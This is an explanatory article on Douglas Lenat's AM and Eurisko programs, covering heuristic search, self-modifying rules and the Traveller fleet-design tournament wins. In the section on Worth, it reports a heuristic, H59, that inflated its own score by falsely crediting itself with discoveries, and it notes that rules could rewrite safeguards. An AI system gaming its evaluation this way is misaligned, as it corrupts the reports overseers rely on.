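# Eurisko: how Lenat's Automated Mathematician led to a program that rewrote its own heuristics

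## What was the Automated Mathematician, and why did it stall?

Eurisko was a computer program that searched for new concepts in several subjects, including number theory, war-game fleet design and microchip design. It also searched for new rules to guide its own search. Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, conceived it in 1976 and published descriptions of it in 1982 and 1983. It grew out of AM, a program Lenat wrote for his doctorate at Stanford University, whose name originally stood for Automated Mathematician. AM started from elementary facts about sets and, in about an hour of computing, arrived at numbers, primes and some famous statements about them. Then its results got steadily worse. Lenat designed Eurisko to fix that decline, and its design is hard to understand without knowing how AM was designed.

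AM ran on heuristics, which are rules of thumb that suggest, rule out or judge a step without guaranteeing success. Mathematicians often use the heuristic "look at extreme cases", for example. In a typical game-playing program of the period, a procedure listed the legal moves and the heuristics eliminated most of them. AM had no such list. Its heuristics were its only source of things to do, and without them it would have done nothing. Lenat (1976) pointed out in *AM* that deleting a rule therefore shrank the search instead of widening it.

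### Slots, tasks and the agenda

Lenat wrote AM in Lisp, a programming language that stores both programs and data as lists, so Lisp code can take apart other Lisp code, change it and run the result. Each mathematical concept in AM had its own record, which Lenat later called a unit, with about 25 named fields, or slots ("facets" in the thesis). Once AM had filled it in, the record for prime numbers held three equivalent definitions, the examples 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17, the near misses 0 and 1, pointers to more general and more special concepts, some conjectures, and a Worth of 800, a score from 0 to 1000 for how valuable the concept had proved so far.

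AM began with 115 concepts, roughly those Lenat thought a four-year-old has, such as sets, lists, equality, union, and chaining one operation to another. It had no numbers and no notion of proof. Each concept was stored as a record, and most slots in most records were blank. AM only filled in slots, checked them, and created new records along the way. With a couple of hundred concepts and ten or twenty blanks in each, there were some 4,000 possible tasks at any moment, each taking ten or twenty seconds, so nearly everything depended on the order in which AM did them. It therefore kept an agenda, a list of proposed tasks ranked by the reasons for doing them.

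In its main loop, AM took the top task from its agenda, such as "fill in examples of primes", and gathered the rules that might help. Lenat had attached each rule to the most general concept it suited, so AM looked for rules under primes first, then under more general concepts, moving through numbers towards "any concept". It then ran the rules it had found. Each rule had an if-part, which tested the situation, and a then-part, which could write an entry in a slot, create a new concept, or add a task to the agenda with a reason and a rating for that reason. When the task's allowance of time and memory ran out, AM went back to the agenda.

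One formula turned the ratings into a priority. For a task with reasons rated R1, R2 and so on, which applies an action A to a slot F of a concept C:

priority = [√(R1² + R2² + …) ÷ 1000] × [0.2 × Worth(A) + 0.3 × Worth(F) + 0.5 × Worth(C)]

The first bracket never exceeds 1. For example, the task "check examples of primes" has four reasons, rated 200, 300, 200 and 500. The square root of the sum of their squares is about 648, which makes the first bracket 0.648. With Worths of 100 for checking, 700 for the examples slot and 800 for primes, the second bracket is 630. The priority is the product of the two brackets, about 408. The highest-rated reason alone would have given a priority of 315.

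Lenat made the formula up as a first guess and never had cause to change it. His experiments suggest that AM didn't depend much on the exact numbers. When he set the Worth of every starting concept to 200, AM made much the same discoveries in the same order but took about three times as long over each. Picking at random among the top twenty tasks also made it about three times slower. It slowed by at least a couple of orders of magnitude only when he made the Worths equal, kept every task forever and picked from the whole agenda at random. The choice of starting concepts mattered more, since AM never reached numbers without Equality.

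### From equal lists to Goldbach's conjecture

AM depended on Equality because it reached numbers by generalizing that test. One early task called for examples of equal lists, and random pairs of lists are almost never equal; in Lenat's illustration, 244 pairs yield two successes. One of AM's rules proposes generalizing any test that succeeds sometimes but very rarely, and one of the resulting tests was "same size". A rule called CANONIZE then took both tests and built a function whose outputs for two lists are equal exactly when the lists have the same size. The function replaces every element with the letter T, so (A B C) and (X Y Z) both become (T T T), which can represent the number 3.

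Lenat named these objects Numbers. Restricting old operations to them produced much of arithmetic. Pooling two collections of Ts is addition, and removing one from another is subtraction. AM reached multiplication by four separate routes, which raised its Worth. Another rule was to study the inverse of any interesting operation, and it led AM from multiplication to "divisors of", which maps 12 to {1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 12}.

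The thesis prints a log of what came next. Task 65 filled in 26 examples of divisors-of. Task 66 applied the extreme-cases rule, under which, if an operation maps A into B, AM defines the set of members of A that map to extreme members of B, in this case very small sets of divisors. AM found no numbers with 0 divisors, one with 1, 24 with 2, and 11 with 3. To look for a pattern among the 11, it picked 49, looked up which other concepts 49 belonged to (odd numbers and perfect squares), and tried both on the other ten. Only "perfect square" fit them all. Task 67 took the square roots of the 11 numbers, and every root had exactly two divisors. The converse held on the data too, and the score of "numbers with 2 divisors" rose from 100 to 600. The user then typed in the name "primes" for them.

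In task 79, AM studied the inverse of multiplication, which lists every group of numbers with a given product. For 12, the groups are (12), (2 6), (2 2 3) and (3 4). From that one example AM generated 13 candidate regularities. It tested them on the 26 examples it had, and two passed. One was that the list always includes a group made up only of primes. On the next task AM found that, leaving aside the numbers 0 and 1, the list includes exactly one such group, which is the unique factorization theorem.

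AM arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, in the same way, using addition in place of multiplication. In Task 84, it examined the inverse of addition, which lists every way of breaking a number into a sum. The claim that this list always contains a pair of primes failed for 11, so AM weakened "always" to "usually" and defined an operation, Prime-add, that lists only the prime pairs: for 10, (3 7) and (5 5). Task 106, which ran during a slack period when nothing on the agenda scored above 200, collected the numbers that have at least one such pair. Every even number in the sample qualified except 0 and 2. AM printed the conjecture along with a forecast that it would be "cute but useless". The forecast came from a rule that rated conjectures by how their concepts had originated. Primes had arisen from divisors, so the rule favored conjectures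 that tied primes to multiplication or division, and this one tied them to addition.

Ken Haase, who rebuilt much of AM at MIT, gives a different account in *Discovery Systems* (1987). He says AM restricted addition to primes and found that the sums were exactly the even numbers. The sums are not all even, since 2 + 3 = 5. AM did restrict addition to primes, but the result was twin primes. If two primes add up to a third, one of them has to be 2, so the other prime and the sum differ by 2.

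### What an hour bought

In a good run, the Automated Mathematician, guided by roughly 250 rules, added some 200 concepts to its original 115. In *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, a 1982 article on chip design, Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons judged about half of the new concepts to be reasonable mathematics. Lenat rated them more favorably in his thesis, where he counted about 130 as acceptable, including some two dozen significant ones, and sixty or seventy as "real losers", such as the set of even primes.

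AM proved none of its conjectures. It checked them against examples, and this sometimes led it to false conclusions. In one run it looked at multiplications whose product is a perfect square, found only a few, and concluded that the factors must also be squares. That is false, since 2 × 8 = 16, but AM merged the two concepts anyway, with little harm.

Almost everything AM found was already known. Its best candidate for a new discovery was a class of numbers that have more divisors than any smaller number. Lenat had thought the topic a waste of time, then worked out a small theory of it by hand, and then learned that Ramanujan had defined the same numbers in 1915. Lenat described the reported runs as unguided, but the log of the best one shows that the user gave AM new algorithms for square roots, factorings and divisors. G. D. Ritchie and F. K. Hanna later published a critique of how Lenat's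 thesis presented the program.

### Why it worked at all

Two hundred concepts, at least half of them useful, is a lot for a program that mostly alters definitions. In *EURISKO*, his 1983 article on the successor program, Lenat offered an explanation that the thesis lacks. AM was essentially a program that wrote programs, because each concept's definition was a piece of Lisp code. It worked mainly through mutation operators, procedures that make a new definition by altering or combining old ones, such as unwinding a loop, removing a recursion, dropping an argument, or substituting one function for another. The hit rate, the share of results that turn out useful, was high because John McCarthy had built ties to the foundations of mathematics into Lisp, so a small change to a useful mathematical definition in Lisp tends to give another useful one.

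The equality example shows how little editing this takes. A Lisp definition of equal lists compares their first elements, then does the same for the remainders. Deleting the comparison of elements leaves a test for equal length, which is the basis for the concept of number. Similarly, a definition of SetOfSets checks that its argument is a set and that every member is a set. Changing Set to List in the second check gives sets of lists, and changing it in both gives lists of lists, which are both sensible objects. Another one-word edit, using the same variable for both arguments of an operation, turns multiplication into squaring and addition into doubling.

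The evidence for this account comes mostly from what happened when Lenat applied the same operators to heuristics, which he had also written as single blocks of Lisp code. The operators almost always produced useless rules, and often worse than useless ones. So they were not effective for invention in general, and something about mathematical definitions in Lisp suited them. Eurisko addressed the problem by dividing each rule among many small slots.

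Lenat himself raised the less flattering possibility that the heuristics might be known mathematics in disguise, appealing to a mathematician's intuition because the results they led to had shaped that intuition. He did not believe this, and one of his experiments supported him. When he gave AM a handful of concepts from plane geometry, with no new rules, it derived congruent and similar triangles. But geometry is old mathematics too, and an unexplored field would have been a harder test.

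### Why it stopped

Lenat blamed the stall on AM's rules. Of about 250, 121 belonged to the general record "any concept", and some specific operations had none. When AM created a new concept, it could fill in a definition and look for examples, but it could rarely write a heuristic for it. The further it got from sets, the more it had to handle numbers with rules meant for objects in general, which were far too broad. Lenat and colleagues note that the rules that guided AM well enough among sets could not keep it away from ideas such as numbers that are both odd and even. AM did define exponentiation, but it found no obvious properties and dropped the concept. It also never mastered remainders or greatest common divisors, which it needed to get far in number theory.

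Lenat gave two reasons why AM could not write the missing rules. The first was that heuristics are mostly compiled hindsight, so it is hard to have them before the experience they sum up. The second was a design mistake. The if-part of a rule could be any Lisp test that ran in under a tenth of a second and had no side effects. Such free-form code was very hard for AM to inspect or build, and Lenat had not foreseen that it would need to.

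The Lisp account also suggests that AM stalled because its definitions were increasingly built on one another. If small edits often produce useful concepts because short Lisp definitions are so often meaningful, they should do so less often as those layers accumulate. The end of AM's best run seems to fit this explanation. After chaining operations together easily, AM chained Compose to Compose, then chained the results, and spent about twenty tasks filling in and checking what are described in the log as "losing compositions".

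Haase blamed CANONIZE, the rule that took AM from sets to numbers. This was AM's most important step, and AM used the rule only once. Haase argued that it could not have worked a second time. It recognized only a few ways in which two lists can differ, such as the order or identity of their elements, and the numbers it produced were lists of identical Ts, which have no such structure left for it to work on. In Haase's view, a discovery program must be able to work on the concepts it produces, or it gets stuck at the level it has reached. His own program, Cyrano, had a version of the rule that built true classes ("all lists with five elements") instead of tokens. He hoped Cyrano would go on to find modular arithmetic and fractions, but it had not done so by 1987.

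This explains well why AM never made a second jump of the same size, but it explains the general decay less well. AM's other rules could still use numbers, and its best run continued for more than two hundred tasks after producing them, with primes and unique factorization among the results. By the end, AM had no way to judge which results deserved more work, a problem closer to Lenat's complaint than to Haase's.

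### Heuristics as one more domain

Lenat's solution was to apply the same method to the heuristics themselves. If heuristics could guide a program to new concepts in set theory, perhaps they could also guide it to new heuristics. Heuristics would become another domain for the program to explore, alongside sets and numbers. The first open problem listed in his thesis is to devise rules that can operate on rules and produce new ones, and Lenat guessed that the right ten such rules might fix at least part of the trouble.

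Lenat thought of AM in the autumn of 1974, coded it the following summer, and issued his thesis at Stanford in July 1976. He also conceived Eurisko that year. By April 1977 he was at Carnegie Mellon University. According to a cover note to that month's draft of *Designing a Rule System That Searches for Scientific Discoveries* (Lenat and Harris, 1977), he was finalizing the design of AM's successor. One of Eurisko's basic records bears his name and a date in April 1979, and by 1982 he was publishing from Stanford again. Adding heuristics as a domain had seemed straightforward in 1976, but in the 1983 article Lenat conceded that it had turned out to be much harder and that the first successes had only just come.

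## How did Eurisko store, change and judge its own heuristics?

In 1976 Lenat began letting AM's heuristics work on one another. The mutation operators almost always failed, and he later blamed the way he had stored the rules. Each heuristic now had its own unit, as each mathematical concept did, but only its IF and THEN slots determined what it did. Each of these slots held a single block of Lisp, which in many rules ran to more than a page.

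Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, observed that most small changes to a program either do nothing or cause serious damage. Adding an argument that the code never uses does nothing. Removing one of two tests joined by AND might broaden a rule or make it crash, because Lisp programmers also use AND to mean "run the second test only if the first has passed". For example, if the first test checks that a position on a grid exists and the second looks up what is there, the second is unsafe on its own. An operator with only a page of Lisp to go on cannot tell whether the second test depends on the first.

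### Smaller pieces

The remedy was to divide up the blocks, which Lenat did not consider until 1979. He and his colleagues looked for recurring passages in the IF and THEN code and gave each kind its own slot. Many rules ended by printing something, for example, so they defined a slot called ThenFinallyPrint and moved the print commands there. They repeated this until IF and THEN were empty and they could drop both. The average piece of code in a slot fell from 60 lines to 3, and the old operators began to produce a high share of useful rules. Lenat gives no hit rates for the two formats, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. He credits the computer scientist Saul Amarel with predicting both the problem and its solution many years earlier.

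Lenat (1982), in *The Nature of Heuristics*, printed one rule in the new format. The rule is to generalize any test that almost never succeeds, the same advice that had led AM to numbers. Separate If slots check that the program has just finished a task about a test, that the test succeeds less than 5% of the time, and that at least 10 seconds of processor time and 300 memory cells are available. One Then slot adds a task to the agenda. Another lowers the Worth of the test by 10% and of its specializations by 50%, and raises the Worth of its generalizations by 20%. Other slots hold the rule's own Worth (600), its origin and its average running time.

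An operator editing one of these slots had much more information to guide its changes. For instance, every entry in the slot ThenDefineNewConcepts was a series of calls that create units, and each unit should take about ten seconds to create. Replacing one of these calls with another therefore had a good chance of producing a sensible rule. AM had the same advantage by luck, because Lisp suited mathematics.

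### Why a variant of a good rule might work

Small slots let Eurisko alter a rule without breaking it. Lenat's 1982 article offers a theory about whether the altered rule would be useful. The theory uses a function, Appropriateness(action, situation), that measures how well an action suits a situation. Its central assumption is that this function is continuous in both variables and does not change with time. If so, an action that works in one situation will work in similar ones, slightly different actions will work too, and a rule that would have helped in the past is worth keeping. This gives a reason to search among close variants of a successful rule.

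Lenat knew that the assumption is false as stated. For example, drawing a diagram works well for testing a conjecture in geometry but badly in topology, where any function one draws will look smooth even if the conjecture doesn't require it. So he claimed only that, in a complex and poorly understood world, it is often useful to act as though the assumption were true, and he pointed out that this claim is itself a heuristic.

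Lenat and two senior AI researchers, Herbert Simon and Woody Bledsoe, arranged all 243 of AM's rules in a tree 12 levels deep, from the most general to the most specific. Most of the specific rules were no more powerful than the general ones above them, and the three men reduced the tree to fewer than 50 rules on four levels. This was a more specific reason for doubt, because it suggested that specializing a rule often doesn't improve it. Lenat replied that a rule can be better in many ways, such as speed or clarity, so a specialization with no advantage on one measure may have one on another. That is true, but accepting more kinds of improvement also makes it easier to call a new rule useful.

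### Slots and loops as units

Eurisko was written in RLL, the Representation Language Language, which Lenat built with Russ Greiner and Greg Harris. RLL describes itself, with a unit for each kind of slot, so a rule can inspect or change a slot just as it can a concept such as prime numbers. The unit for IsA, the slot that lists the classes a thing belongs to, records that IsA can apply to anything and that its inverse is Examples. So when a rule adds "odd number" to the IsA slot of 7, Eurisko also adds 7 to the examples of odd numbers.

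A slot's unit could also hold a definition for computing the slot's value. To run a rule, Eurisko looked up the slot for the rule's complete compiled code. If that slot was empty, Eurisko used its definition to assemble the code from the rule's If code and Then code. It computed these from smaller slots in the same way, until it reached slots that a person or a rule had filled in. Eurisko then compiled the assembled pieces and stored the result until one of them changed. Lenat could therefore split a slot into smaller ones while older rules, whose code was still in a single slot, kept running.

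Because slots were units, Eurisko could create new ones. One rule proposed splitting any kind of slot that held, on average, three times as many entries as slots in general. In chip design, the Parts slot held dozens and sometimes hundreds of entries, and Eurisko replaced it with separate slots for parts such as gates, doped regions and wires. Lenat put the average at one new kind of slot for every seven new heuristics, although in mathematics he counted 7 slots to 11 heuristics. By the time of the 1982 article, Eurisko had almost a thousand kinds of slots, over a hundred of them useful for describing heuristics.

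Because units had so many slots, a single entry could express a whole rule. In the unit for primes, the DefinedUsing slot named the concept from which primes were defined (divisors), and the GoodConjecUnits slot listed the concepts that shared promising conjectures with primes. Eurisko found that in many units the entries in DefinedUsing also appeared in GoodConjecUnits. It recorded in the unit for DefinedUsing that this slot was a special case of GoodConjecUnits. From then on, whenever it defined one concept from another, it looked for conjectures linking the two. Lenat said that AM had lacked this common-sense rule, which favors unique factorization over Goldbach's conjecture. In AM's log, however, a hand-written rule had already marked Goldbach's conjecture down on similar grounds.

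The control loop consisted of units too. One unit described a general cycle of selecting something, executing it and reviewing the outcome. Eurisko ran three nested versions of this cycle. The outer loop chose a topic, such as games or number theory, and stayed with it for minutes to days. The middle loop chose a task from that topic's agenda, and the inner loop chose a rule and ran it. AM had used a single agenda. Because discoveries often come in bursts, Lenat gave each topic its own agenda so that Eurisko would not drop a topic as soon as its results slowed.

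Before starting a task, Eurisko recalculated its priority, because the reasons for a task can become outdated while it waits. If the task's priority had fallen below that of the next one, it went back on the agenda. Otherwise, Eurisko gathered the relevant rules, as AM had done, and used further rules to decide how to run them. When time was short, it checked each rule's time requirement early. When many rules might apply, it could run one quick test on all of them and rank those that passed. A task that failed usually went back on the agenda along with new tasks that might help it succeed.

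### Rules that edit rules

Eurisko began with no separate class for rules about rules, because Lenat saw no advantage in one. For example, one rule lowered the Worth of anything whose results had always been numerous and worthless, whether it was a mathematical operation or a heuristic. Eurisko later defined a class of "metarules" itself, and kept it because such rules took much longer to run on other rules than on ordinary concepts. To test a rule, Eurisko might first have to create and test a dozen concepts.

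Lenat gives one full example of a rule being edited. A heuristic called H12 had been used many times, though he doesn't say what it did. Another rule advised generalizing any operator with a long record of success, and heuristics counted as operators, so a task to generalize H12 went on an agenda. H12's IfPotentiallyRelevant slot held a preliminary test whose conditions were joined by AND. When the task's turn came, one of the rules that applied replaced AND with OR, creating a variant, H12′.

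With OR, any one condition was enough, so H12′ passed the preliminary test much more often. But it was truly relevant no more often than H12, and the preliminary test was not noticeably faster. The change had gained nothing. Eurisko deleted H12′ and wrote several rules, each of which would have prevented the mistake:

- never replace AND by OR in an If slot of a heuristic;
- never generalize a heuristic's IfPotentiallyRelevant slot;
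- never change the main connective in a slot.

One failure was not enough to determine which of these lessons was right, and most were bound to be too broad. Eurisko therefore gave each lesson only some chance of being followed and recorded how well it worked. The ban on replacing AND with OR survived, as did a variant of the ban on generalizing the preliminary test.

The 1982 article describes a similar case with a worse outcome. A rule that proposed new specializations was supposed to fire only if no slot to specialize had been chosen yet. An edit to its AND removed that condition, and the altered rule produced a continuous stream of new tasks until another rule destroyed it. Eurisko again ended up with a ban on replacing AND. Lenat called the ban completely new, but added that Eurisko had built it from existing templates, so its form already existed.

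Eurisko also applied rules to themselves. One rule was to try specializing anything that was sometimes useful but always took a lot of resources. Lenat reports that the rule itself fitted this description, and that Eurisko used it to produce more efficient versions of the rule. The 1982 article gives figures for what is probably the same rule, worded there as advice to specialize anything that is "only occasionally useful". Lenat ran the experiment twice, and for the second run he started Eurisko afresh but kept the four new rules it had rated highest.

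| New heuristics produced | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| More specialized and potentially more useful | 2 | 2 |
| Apparently more specialized, but really the same | 4 | 4 |
| Narrower, with the same action | 180 | 9 |
| So narrow that they would essentially never fire | 107 | 20 |
| Wrong and harmful | 5 | 4 |

The four rules were two improved versions of the original, the ban on replacing AND, and a better test for duplicates. One of the improved versions changed only slots that affect what a rule does, which ruled out "specializations" that merely altered a rule's English description. The number of tasks fell from 500 to 75, and processor time fell from 34 minutes to 9.

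The gain was in avoiding waste, since both runs produced two promising rules. Only pruning rules added by hand could remove any of the four harmful ones. The second run repeated the problem that the four rules had come from, so it is weak evidence of how they would have done on other problems. *The Nature of Heuristics* (Lenat, 1980), a December draft of the later article, described the rule's application to itself without counts and called its specializations "possible", so the runs probably came later.

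### Worth and its loopholes

Eurisko used scores to decide which rules and concepts to keep, but a single score could be ambiguous. In June 1981 Lenat typed in a unit called EnergyGun for Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a wargame about designing fleets of spaceships. The unit had two scores, both initially 500. Worth measured how useful energy guns are on a ship. MyWorth measured how useful the unit had been to Eurisko, taking account of the computing time it had wasted and whether changes to it had produced anything useful. The prefix "My" marked facts about the record rather than the thing it described.

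The Worth of energy guns dropped to 100 because simulated battles showed that a ship could carry enough armor to be immune to them, so ships that relied on energy guns lost. Their MyWorth dropped to 400 after Eurisko spent some time looking for analogies with other weapons and found little. The low Worth also led Eurisko to conclude that a weapon that cannot hit anything at one range is probably not worth having in large numbers. The rule was sound but the reasoning behind it was wrong, because although energy guns couldn't hit at long range, their main problem was armor.

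Lenat, as well as the program, judged the worth of heuristics. During the fleet runs, he went through the results each morning, removing heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable and rewarding those he "understood and liked". A good heuristic that he could not understand may have been at a disadvantage.

Heuristics also gained Worth when Eurisko credited them with valuable discoveries. H59, one of the first heuristics Eurisko created, quickly reached a Worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat examined it with some excitement but at first could not see why it was so good. After watching it closely, he found that whenever a new conjecture had a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. In his earlier account of what appears to be the same rule, all it did was add its name to the valuable new concepts just before Eurisko assigned credit.

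This was hard to prevent because rules had full access to Eurisko's code and could alter any safeguard written there. Lenat eventually put a small amount of code in a protected level that the rest of the system could not modify, although he doesn't say exactly what he protected. This departed from the original design, in which everything was open to change.

Another rule was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. It arose during what Lenat called a "daring but ill-advised experiment". The rule was itself machine-made, and Eurisko happened to choose it as one of the first to delete. If it had come up later, Eurisko might have lost most of the heuristics it had created.

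### Changing its own code

Eurisko had units for about 200 common functions of Interlisp, the dialect of Lisp it ran on, and for about half of its own functions. These included EQ, which tests whether two expressions are the same object in memory, and EQUAL, which tests whether they have the same contents. Two separate copies of a list are EQUAL but not EQ. Eurisko correctly conjectured from examples that EQ is a special case of EQUAL. It then used one of its rules to propose putting an EQ test at the front of EQUAL to speed it up. This worked because a bug in Interlisp-D, the version in use, had made EQUAL much too slow on identical objects. The result surprised Lenat, and the bug was then fixed.

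Eurisko also had a general rule for replacing one function with a faster one that often does the same job. It specialized this into "If you can use EQ instead of EQUAL, do it to save time" and went through its own code making substitutions. A few improved the code, but most changes from EQUAL to EQ introduced bugs, and most changes from EQ to EQUAL were useless. Eurisko then defined the class of objects for which the two tests always agree, which Lisp programmers call atoms. It later broke its own running environment by overwriting data attached to atoms. According to Lenat, Eurisko succeeded at programming only when it modified functions that had been written as units, which fits his argument for small slots.

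Lenat had made the control loop out of units so that Eurisko could rewrite that too. This arrangement also let Eurisko explain what it was doing, use records of normal running times to spot a likely infinite loop, and detect rules whose quick preliminary test took longer than the thorough one, which happened many times. But changes to the control code "always resulted in bugs". Lenat blamed an inadequate mastery of programming and of models of learning, but did not make clear whether he meant the program's or his own.

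## What did Eurisko find in fleet design, chip design and mathematics?

Eurisko did badly when it rewrote its own control code, but Lenat reported better results in the subjects he gave it to explore. He counted eight, including heuristics and slots themselves. He thought Eurisko had found both valuable concepts and useful new heuristics in only two of them, fleet design and three-dimensional chip design. It found less in mathematics, the subject AM had explored.

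### Designing a fleet

In Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron (TCS), each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships, and the fleets then fight. More than a hundred pages of rules set out the costs and trade-offs. Thicker armor makes a ship less agile, for example, and a more powerful engine may need more fuel. The battles involve few tactical decisions, so the better design usually wins.

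Nobody connected with Eurisko had played the game or seen it played. Lenat typed in the game's rules and concepts as 146 units, each about half a page long, and added three heuristics for running simulated battles. He also supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships, each fairly fast and moderately armored, with some small weapons and one huge gun. The game's publishers had used linear programming, a standard optimization method, and concluded that about twenty giant ships were best. Most human entrants built something similar.

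The number of possible fleets was far too large to search exhaustively. A ship had about 50 parameters with about 10 values each, which gives 10^50 designs for a single ship. A fleet could contain up to 100 different ships, so there were as many as 10^5000 possible fleets. Each simulated battle took between 2 and 30 minutes. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that it took about 10,000 battles to produce the first winning fleet.

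Eurisko altered existing fleets, threw out illegal ones and ran battles between the rest. After each battle it listed the differences between the two fleets and wrote several general rules, each of which would have favored the winner. It checked these rules against its records of earlier battles. If more than one survived, it designed and tested new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others. When fleet A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, Eurisko kept all the competing rules at a lower Worth and moved on to a very different design.

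The first alterations were random, but patterns soon appeared. Larger fleets of smaller, more heavily armored ships did better, and Eurisko turned these patterns into rules that limited later alterations. Over many battles, armor increased at the expense of agility, and large numbers of small missile weapons replaced the huge guns.

One of the most general rules Eurisko wrote was to choose a value that is nearly, but not quite, extreme. The main ships in the final fleet had an agility of 2, slightly above the minimum, and carried one of each type of small weapon instead of none or many. The fleet had 96 ships out of a possible 100. If a ship has 50 parameters with ten possible values each, and the rule leaves only two values for each, one near each end of the range, the number of possible designs falls from 10^50 to 2^50, or about 10^15. Eurisko already had AM's rule of examining extreme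 cases, which, as Lenat noted in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, had led it to try extreme ships early on.

Throughout June 1981 Lenat left Eurisko running overnight on one or more Xerox 1100 workstations, and in the mornings he culled its rules. By the time he wrote his 1983 article on Eurisko, it had used 1,300 hours of processor time on fleets. Lenat divided the credit for winning about 60/40 between himself and the program and thought that neither could have won alone. In his account, the program produced all the innovative designs and design rules and recognized the significance of most of them, while he recognized the significance of the rest. He also caught some errors that would have wasted a lot of its time. He did not report a run without his interventions, so the 60/40 split is only his impression.

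### The 1981 tournament

The fleet won the national tournament in San Mateo, California, over the July 4 weekend of 1981. *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, by the Traveller fan collins355, transcribes the list of its ships from a gaming magazine. The fleet had 75 armored missile ships built from hollowed-out asteroids, four tenders, four ships with large meson guns, and thirteen specialized ships. The ships were slow but armored almost as heavily as the rules allowed, although popular retellings describe them as a swarm of defenseless, immobile boats.

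Most opponents had about twenty ships, each with one huge gun, low armor and fairly high agility. Lenat described the most common course of a battle:

| Exchanges of fire completed | Eurisko's ships left | Opponent's ships left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 20 |
| 1 | 81 | 15 |
| 2 | 70 | 11 |
| 4 | 46 | 1 |
| 5 | not stated | 0 |

In the first exchange, most of the enemy ships each sank one of Eurisko's 96 ships, about 15 in all. At that rate, the enemy would have needed seven exchanges to sink the whole fleet, even without losing any ships. But Eurisko's missiles sank about five enemy ships in the first exchange, so the enemy's fire weakened quickly. The second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing a shot, and later opponents resigned in the first or second round of combat.

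In the final, unlike in earlier rounds, Lenat's opponent also had slow, heavily armored ships with few large guns. Lenat won with a small, unarmed and extremely agile ship, which he called a lifeboat and which almost nothing could hit. He told his opponent that if the battle went badly, he would leave only this ship in the front line, withdraw the others for repairs and start again, as often as necessary. The opponent checked the figures and surrendered.

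Lenat's accounts differ on who saw the value of the lifeboat, the ship that decided the final. In the 1982 article on chip design, Lenat and colleagues wrote that he noticed one morning that a lifeboat had survived the destruction of its fleet. Eurisko had not fully recognized the importance of this, so he made sure that the tournament fleet included one. The 1983 article presents the lifeboat as one of the program's accidental discoveries and does not mention any part played by Lenat. It adds that a general rule then led Eurisko to look for a ship that could destroy a lifeboat. Eurisko arrived at a slow ship with a large computer and a single accelerator weapon, which was useless against armor but easy to aim.

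The accounts also differ on details. The 1982 article says the fleet won seven consecutive battles, but the 1983 article describes the tournament as a six-round knockout, in which the winner fights at most six. Lenat mentions one lifeboat, but the transcribed list has seven.

The strategy was not beyond human players. Some were moving in the same direction, and a similar but less extreme fleet took second place. Housman (1982), an organizer, wrote in *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* that "Rocks" had won in the game's first year of tournaments instead of the expected wedge-shaped warships, and that the best weapon was the nuclear missile. Because the tournaments were new, Eurisko's opponents had little tournament experience to draw on.

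### New rules, new fleets

The organizers changed the rules to remove the features that Eurisko had exploited. Housman's draft proposed ending repairs, giving every shot some chance of hitting, and deciding battles by the share of each fleet's value lost. In February 1982, organizers of a regional tournament in the San Francisco Bay Area announced a dozen changes only a couple of days in advance. Battles were scored by monetary damage and ended after forty exchanges of fire. Eurisko designed a large ship with huge weapons and no defenses, and Lenat entered forty of them and sent one forward in each exchange. His opponents had spent most of their money on defenses. They destroyed his ships but lost more by value, so his fleet won.

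Eurisko won the national tournament again that July. Most of its ships were now very fast and had no armor, the reverse of its 1981 fleet. The new fleet also included a ship with heavy weapons and almost no defenses, and in the final the opponent resigned without firing because of this ship. Lenat credited the "nearly extreme" rule with helping Eurisko find the design quickly, although having no armor at all is fully extreme rather than nearly so.

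Lenat credits the heavily armed ship for Eurisko's 1982 victory. A popular story says instead that Eurisko won by sinking its own damaged ships, which would otherwise have slowed the fleet. The earliest source for this story is *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, where Lenat lists a ship that fired on itself when damaged as one of several loopholes opened by the new rules. He does not say that this ship decided any battle, and he does not mention it in his fuller account of the victory.

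The second year was a better test of Eurisko's heuristics than the first. Johnson reports that the final rules came out only about a week before the tournament, and Lenat told him that in 1981 the program could not have found a winning fleet that quickly. The heuristics it had learned presumably helped. But Lenat had also learned a lot about the game, and he did not report running the program from scratch under the new rules for comparison.

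Lenat admitted that Eurisko's discoveries were mostly loopholes in the rules of TCS, with little application to real ships. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, from 370 to 100 or from 82 to 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough crew to run the ship. Lenat did not consider the reliance on loopholes a failure, since his aim was to win the tournament. He thought Eurisko's lack of common sense had helped, because most human designers were applying rules that hold in real life.

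Lenat wrote in the 1983 article that he was looking forward to the next tournament, but he did not compete again. In 1984 he told Johnson that the organizers had asked him not to and had threatened to end the tournaments if he won a third time.

### From charge carriers to tiles

Two weeks after the 1981 tournament, Lenat copied Eurisko's unit for the set of all ships and edited it into a unit for the set of all electronic devices. He was working with William Sutherland, who knew both computing and electronics, and James Gibbons, a Stanford engineer who had built some of the first chips with several layers of circuits. Gibbons deposited a film of silicon on an existing chip, melted and recrystallized the film with a laser, and added more layers on top. Few people knew how to design such chips, so a program had little expertise to copy.

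In all three experiments by Lenat and colleagues, Eurisko generated a device, worked out how its outputs depended on its inputs, looked for a known function that matched, and rated the result. For the first experiment, the researchers described devices in terms of charge carriers moving through regions of silicon. Some regions were n-doped (treated so that electrons carry the current) and others p-doped (treated so that "holes", or missing electrons, carry it). Eurisko quickly found the diode and two standard kinds of transistor. This did not surprise the researchers, because they had chosen the building blocks with these devices in mind. Going further would have required many physical equations and rules for when to use them.

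Lenat and his colleagues modeled a device as a block of equal-sized tiles. They had considered describing only the connections between parts, but that allowed too many designs that nobody could build. In the tile model, layers of n-doped, p-doped and "channel" tiles alternate with layers of metal and insulator. A channel tile is almost undoped silicon, which can carry either electrons or holes depending on its neighbors. A metal tile above or below it acts as a switch. A high voltage on the metal connects n-doped tiles on either side of the channel, and a low voltage connects p-doped ones.

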